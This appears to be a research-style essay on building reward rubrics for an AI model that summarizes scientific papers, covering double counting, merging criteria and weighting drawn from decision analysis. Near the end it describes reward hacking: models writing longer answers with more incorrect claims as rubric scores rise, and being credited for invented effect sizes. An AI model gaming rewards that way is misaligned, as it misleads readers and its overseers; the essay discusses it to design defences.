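Suppose a developer trains a model to summarize scientific papers. One paper reports a trial in which people with insomnia slept longer if they took a walk every evening. The model writes two summaries:

- Summary A: "People with insomnia slept longer if they took a walk every evening."
- Summary B: "In a trial with 212 participants, average sleep differed between the two groups by 19 minutes a night. Participants reported their own sleep, so the figures may be inaccurate."

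Summary B never mentions walking or says which group slept longer. The rubric gives 1 point for each of seven criteria:

| Criterion | Summary A | Summary B |
|---|---|---|
| States the paper's main finding | 1 | 0 |
| Tells the reader what the study found | 1 | 0 |
| Conveys the central result | 1 | 0 |
| Opens with a sentence that makes the subject clear | 1 | 0 |
| Gives the sample size | 0 | 1 |
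| Gives the size of the effect | 0 | 1 |
| Names the main limitation | 0 | 1 |
| Total | 4 | 3 |

A wins, but three of its four points are for the same thing. The developer can rewrite the rubric in five steps: name the reader, work out which criteria are means to others, merge criteria that restate each other, drop any means whose end already earns points, and set the weights by considering the whole list together.

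The first four steps follow the accountants' method. Setting the weights also requires decision analysis, because accountants take their weights from prices, and main findings and sample sizes have no separate prices. The JRC's handbook on composite indicators describes GDP as a total whose weights reflect the relative prices of goods.

### Asking why the reader cares

The developer first has to choose a reader, because a criterion can be final for one reader and a means for another, just as the quality of lake water is final for households but a means for anglers. In this example, the reader is a doctor deciding whether to suggest evening walks to patients.

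To find which criteria are means to others, the developer can ask why the doctor would care about each one. Keeney, in *Value-Focused Thinking*, recommends this question to engineers and gives the example of an oil pipeline. Following safety procedures helps ensure good construction, which prevents accidents. Fewer accidents mean fewer deaths and less environmental damage, and they keep the pipeline running, which raises revenue and lowers repair costs. Keeney advises comparing plans only on ends such as lives, environmental damage, costs and revenue, because scoring the means as well "would constitute double counting".

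The JRC gives similar advice about innovation indexes. Research spending is an input and new products are an output, so an index of how well countries innovate should include only the products, or the products per unit of spending.

For the doctor, the answers might look like this:

| Criterion | Why the doctor cares | Does that end already earn points? |
|---|---|---|
| Main finding, in three wordings | To know whether walks help | This is the end |
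| Clear opening | To take in the finding | Yes |
| Size of the effect | To know whether the benefit is worth the trouble | No |
| Sample size | To know how far to trust the finding | No |
| Main limitation | To know how far to trust the finding | No |

It makes sense for the developer to stop asking why once the answer is something the summary itself can give the doctor. The doctor wants to know whether walks help so that patients sleep better, and patients want to sleep better so that they feel well. But a judge can't score a summary on how patients feel next month.

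Sample size is also a means, but nothing else in the rubric gives points for telling the doctor how far to trust the finding, so dropping sample size would leave out something the doctor wants.

### Merging and dropping

The developer merges the three wordings of the main finding into one criterion. They can check that the wordings are restatements by trying to think of a summary that passes one and fails another.

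Only criteria that restate the same requirement should be merged. One way Aich and colleagues deliberately damaged good rubrics was to combine different requirements into a single criterion. This raised the average relevance of the criteria, because a combined criterion covers more of the task. A developer who judges a rewritten rubric by average relevance could therefore merge too much and think the rubric had improved.

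Yu and colleagues already merge criteria. They have several models each write a checklist for the same question, then instruct a model to combine the lists, keeping only the items that most of them support and removing duplicates. Agreement between models therefore affects whether a requirement is included, but not how many times it counts. In *Many Voices, One Reward*, by contrast, similar criteria from different roles all keep their points.

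Merging can make the reward noisier, because errors in three separate verdicts can partly cancel. But a judge that misreads a summary will probably make the same mistake on all three wordings, so the difference should be small.

The developer next removes the criterion for a clear opening, because such an opening is a means of helping the doctor take in the finding. The developer can still ask for one in the model's instructions. Keeney likewise uses means to think of better plans, but not to score them.

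Dropping this criterion changes how some summaries compare, no matter how many points the finding is worth. Under the old rubric, a summary that gives only the finding, in a clear opening sentence, scores 4, and so does one that opens vaguely but later gives both the finding and the size of the effect. Under the new rubric, the second, more informative summary scores one point higher.

### What is the finding worth?

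Four criteria are left. If the sample size, effect size and limitation keep 1 point each and the finding gets w points, A scores w and B scores 3. A wins only if w is greater than 3.

The old rubric gave A three points for the finding and one for presenting it clearly, which implicitly set w at 4 for this comparison. Weighting the four remaining criteria equally would not be neutral either, since it would set w at 1 and B would win 3 to 1.

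The doctor would probably choose A, because B doesn't say what helped anyone sleep. The old rubric therefore ranked the two summaries correctly, but only by luck. Part of B's problem is that an effect of 19 minutes means little without its direction, so the developer might also link the two criteria, as GEAR does.

Choosing between A and B shows only that w is above 3. Any such w ranks every pair of summaries in the same way, because the three details together can never outweigh the finding. But training responds to average rewards, so the exact value of w still matters. Suppose one style of summary always gives the three details and never the finding, while another gives the finding half the time and never the details. If a doctor prefers the second style, 0.5w must be greater than 3, so w must be above 6.

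*On Attribute Weighting in Value Trees* (Pöyhönen, 1998) explains that a weight should measure the value of moving from the worst level of a criterion to the best. Someone may say that salary matters most in choosing a job, but would not take a worse job for a trivial raise. In a rubric, the weight should measure the value of moving from failing a criterion to passing it. If the judge accepts "more research is needed" as a limitation, passing the limitations criterion is worth very little to the doctor, however important limitations are in general.

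### Longer lists get more weight

When people assign points to each criterion, their answers depend on how the list is split into criteria. In *The Effects of Splitting Attributes on Weights in Multiattribute Utility Measurement*, Weber, Eisenführ and von Winterfeldt (1988) asked people to weight the same three objectives, described by three, four, five or six attributes. People gave an objective significantly more weight when it was described in more detail. The effect appeared with several ways of asking, though it was somewhat weaker when the researchers inferred the weights from judgments of whole options.

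Pöyhönen and Hämäläinen (1998) objected in *Notes on the Weighting Biases in Value Trees* that early studies had relied on group averages, which don't describe individuals and tend toward equal weights. The criticism was fair, but Pöyhönen's later experiment found that individuals' weights changed too.

Hämäläinen and Alaja (2008), in *The threat of weighting biases in environmental decision analysis*, tested whether instruction and training could stop people from giving a group of attributes more total weight the more attributes it contains. They had students and local residents weight the effects of regulating a real lake and river. Most of the students avoided this bias, but nearly all the residents showed it. The students' success may not mean much, because Marttunen, Belton and Lienert (2018), in *Are objectives hierarchy related biases observed in practice?*, note that some of them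 treated the task as a calculation exercise.

Pöyhönen thinks part of the cause is that people use numbers mainly to show a ranking. For example, someone might give the finding 10 points and "details of the study" 8, so the finding gets 56 percent of the weight. If the list shows the three details separately, the same person might give them 8, 7 and 6. The finding still ranks first, but its share has fallen to 10/31, or 32 percent.

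Another explanation is that people start from equal weights and don't move far enough from them. *Quantifying and Mitigating the Splitting Bias and Other Value Tree-Induced Weighting Biases* uses this idea to estimate and correct the error. Suppose the doctor thinks the finding deserves 4/7 of the weight, or 57 percent, but moves only halfway there from equal weights. On a list with three wordings of the finding and three details, the finding starts at 50 percent and ends at 54. On the merged list of four, it starts at 25 percent and ends at 41, so the details outweigh the finding and B wins. Merging can therefore replace a weight that is too high with one that is too low, unless the developer checks the result against whole summaries.

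Experts disagree about whether it helps to weight groups of criteria first and then divide each group's weight. Montibeller and von Winterfeldt (2015), in *Cognitive and Motivational Biases in Decision and Risk Analysis*, recommend this as one remedy for splitting. But Marttunen and colleagues examined 61 real environmental and energy decisions, most of which used this method, and found signs of the opposite error. In 71 percent of 103 sets of weights, criteria in the smallest group had a higher average weight than those in the largest. If the doctor gave half the weight to the finding and half to the details, w would be 3 and the summaries would tie. The people in the 61 decisions may really have cared more about the criteria in small groups, and Marttunen and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can tell from the weights alone.

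With only four criteria, the developer can avoid groups and have the doctor compare whole summaries, much as economists can value a whole package first. Direct comparisons can also be biased. In *Anchoring Bias in the Tradeoff Procedure Within Multi-Attribute Value Theory*, Sun, Kroesen and Rezaei (2026) had 336 people make tradeoffs about choosing an apartment. The resulting weights depended on whether each tradeoff involved the most or least important attribute. Using both reduced the bias, so the doctor should compare the other criteria with both the finding and the least important criterion.

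A short list is also easier to weight. The JRC says that dividing a budget of points among indicators works best with no more than 10 to 12 of them, and that a longer list can put experts under serious mental strain. Many medical rubrics have about 30 criteria.

Even experts' weights may need checking. Aich and colleagues had a language model play a panel of five characters and judge which criteria were essential in 48 expert-written rubrics. In 10 of the rubrics, the experts tended to give higher weights to the criteria that the panel thought less essential. Since the panel was simulated, the experts may have been right in some of these cases.

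### The same summaries for other readers

Suppose the doctor settles on 4 points for the finding. Two other readers might want different rubrics. Someone scanning a hundred summaries to decide which papers to read will get the details from the papers. A clear opening saves them time, and nothing else in the rubric gives points for that, so the criterion for a clear opening stays. The author of a review wants to choose trials by their methods, since choosing them by their results would bias the review.

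| | Old rubric | Doctor | Person choosing papers to read | Author of a review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main finding | 3 | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| Clear opening | 1 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Sample size | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Size of the effect | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Main limitation | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| **Summary A** | 4 | 4 | 6 | 0 |
| **Summary B** | 3 | 3 | 0 | 2 |

If one model has to write the same summary for everybody, the developer must also decide how much each reader counts. Suppose a share s of the readers are doctors and the rest are writing reviews, and a point is worth the same to both groups. A scores 4s on average and B scores 3s + 2(1 − s), so A wins if more than two thirds of the readers are doctors. It would be better to tell the model who is reading and use a separate rubric for each kind of reader.

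### When to keep a means

Sometimes a judge can't observe the end and needs a substitute. The JRC gives the example of an index that should include the number of employees who use computers, but can use the number who have access to them if nobody has that figure. Sample size is a similar substitute in the doctor's rubric, because a judge can easily check whether a summary gives it, but not whether the doctor will trust the finding to the right degree.

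Such a stand-in should take over all or part of the end's weight, not add to it. If knowing how far to trust the finding is worth 2 points and the sample size provides half of what the doctor needs to know this, the sample size should get 1 of those points. People tend to give stand-ins too much weight. Marttunen and colleagues describe an experiment on pollution controls in which participants did this with emissions, which stood for illness. Montibeller and von Winterfeldt suggest weighting the end itself and then modeling how the stand-in affects it.

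Rewarding a means can also guide a model early in training, when it may state the finding too rarely to learn from the points for doing so. For example, the rubric could give a quarter of a point for a clear opening. Since the doctor's other weights are whole numbers, this bonus could break ties between summaries but never reverse their order. The developer should still remove it once the model states the finding regularly, or the model will keep learning to polish its openings.

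The third reason to keep a means is that the measure of the end is easy to game. A judge that doesn't check the paper may give a point for an invented effect size. The developer could require the summary to quote the sentence that contains the figure, and a program can check that the sentence appears in the paper. Quoting the paper is only a means to a correct figure, but it is harder to fake. To avoid double counting, the developer can make the quotation a condition for the existing point. This reason wouldn't justify scoring a clear opening, because a model can easily write one without knowing what the paper found.

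Every criterion in the example rewards a summary for including something, and this is typical. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) classified 12,956 criteria from the rubrics for 500 prompts. Criteria for including something carried 90.2 percent of the weight, and criteria for avoiding something 8.6 percent. As training raised the scores on rubrics like these, answers became longer and contained more incorrect claims, although this correlation doesn't prove the rubrics were the cause.

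Merging and dropping criteria won't reveal what is missing from a list. Keeney cites research in which people named only about half of the values that mattered to them in a decision, and the ones they left out were just as important. The doctor's rubric should probably include a penalty for claims that the paper doesn't support.

*Eat Your Precision* includes a prompt for setting the size of such a penalty. The prompt asks the judge to make the penalty at least as large as the number of points the answer could gain from the criteria that the rule protects. A summary that invents a sample size and an effect size could gain 2 points, so the penalty should be at least 2. But if the judge already checks the figures against the paper, the summary gets no points for invented ones, and the penalty counts the same mistake again.

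### Steps without a test in AI training

Support for these steps comes mostly from decisions about things like pipelines and lakes. In AI training, the closest test of working out which criteria serve which others is GEAR's graph in *Mitigating False Credit Propagation*, which improved answers. But GEAR never drops a criterion that serves another one already earning points. Nobody seems to have trained models on the same rubric with and without such criteria, or tested whether naming the reader first leads to better rubrics.

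The evidence on merging is indirect. In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, giving duplicates no weight didn't help, but other weights changed at the same time. Aich and colleagues say the natural next experiment is to train models on clean and damaged rubrics and compare what they learn.

Researchers have done more to test ways of setting weights. ICW, which has a language model compare criteria in pairs, did better than equal weights, but the people who would read the answers might choose different weights.

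An experiment on merging should compare different values of w, because rewording the rubric without changing the total weight on the finding would hardly affect the rewards. Researchers could train one model with the finding worth 1 point, another with it worth 4, and a third with a weight chosen by a group of doctors. Other doctors could then compare the summaries without knowing which model wrote them.
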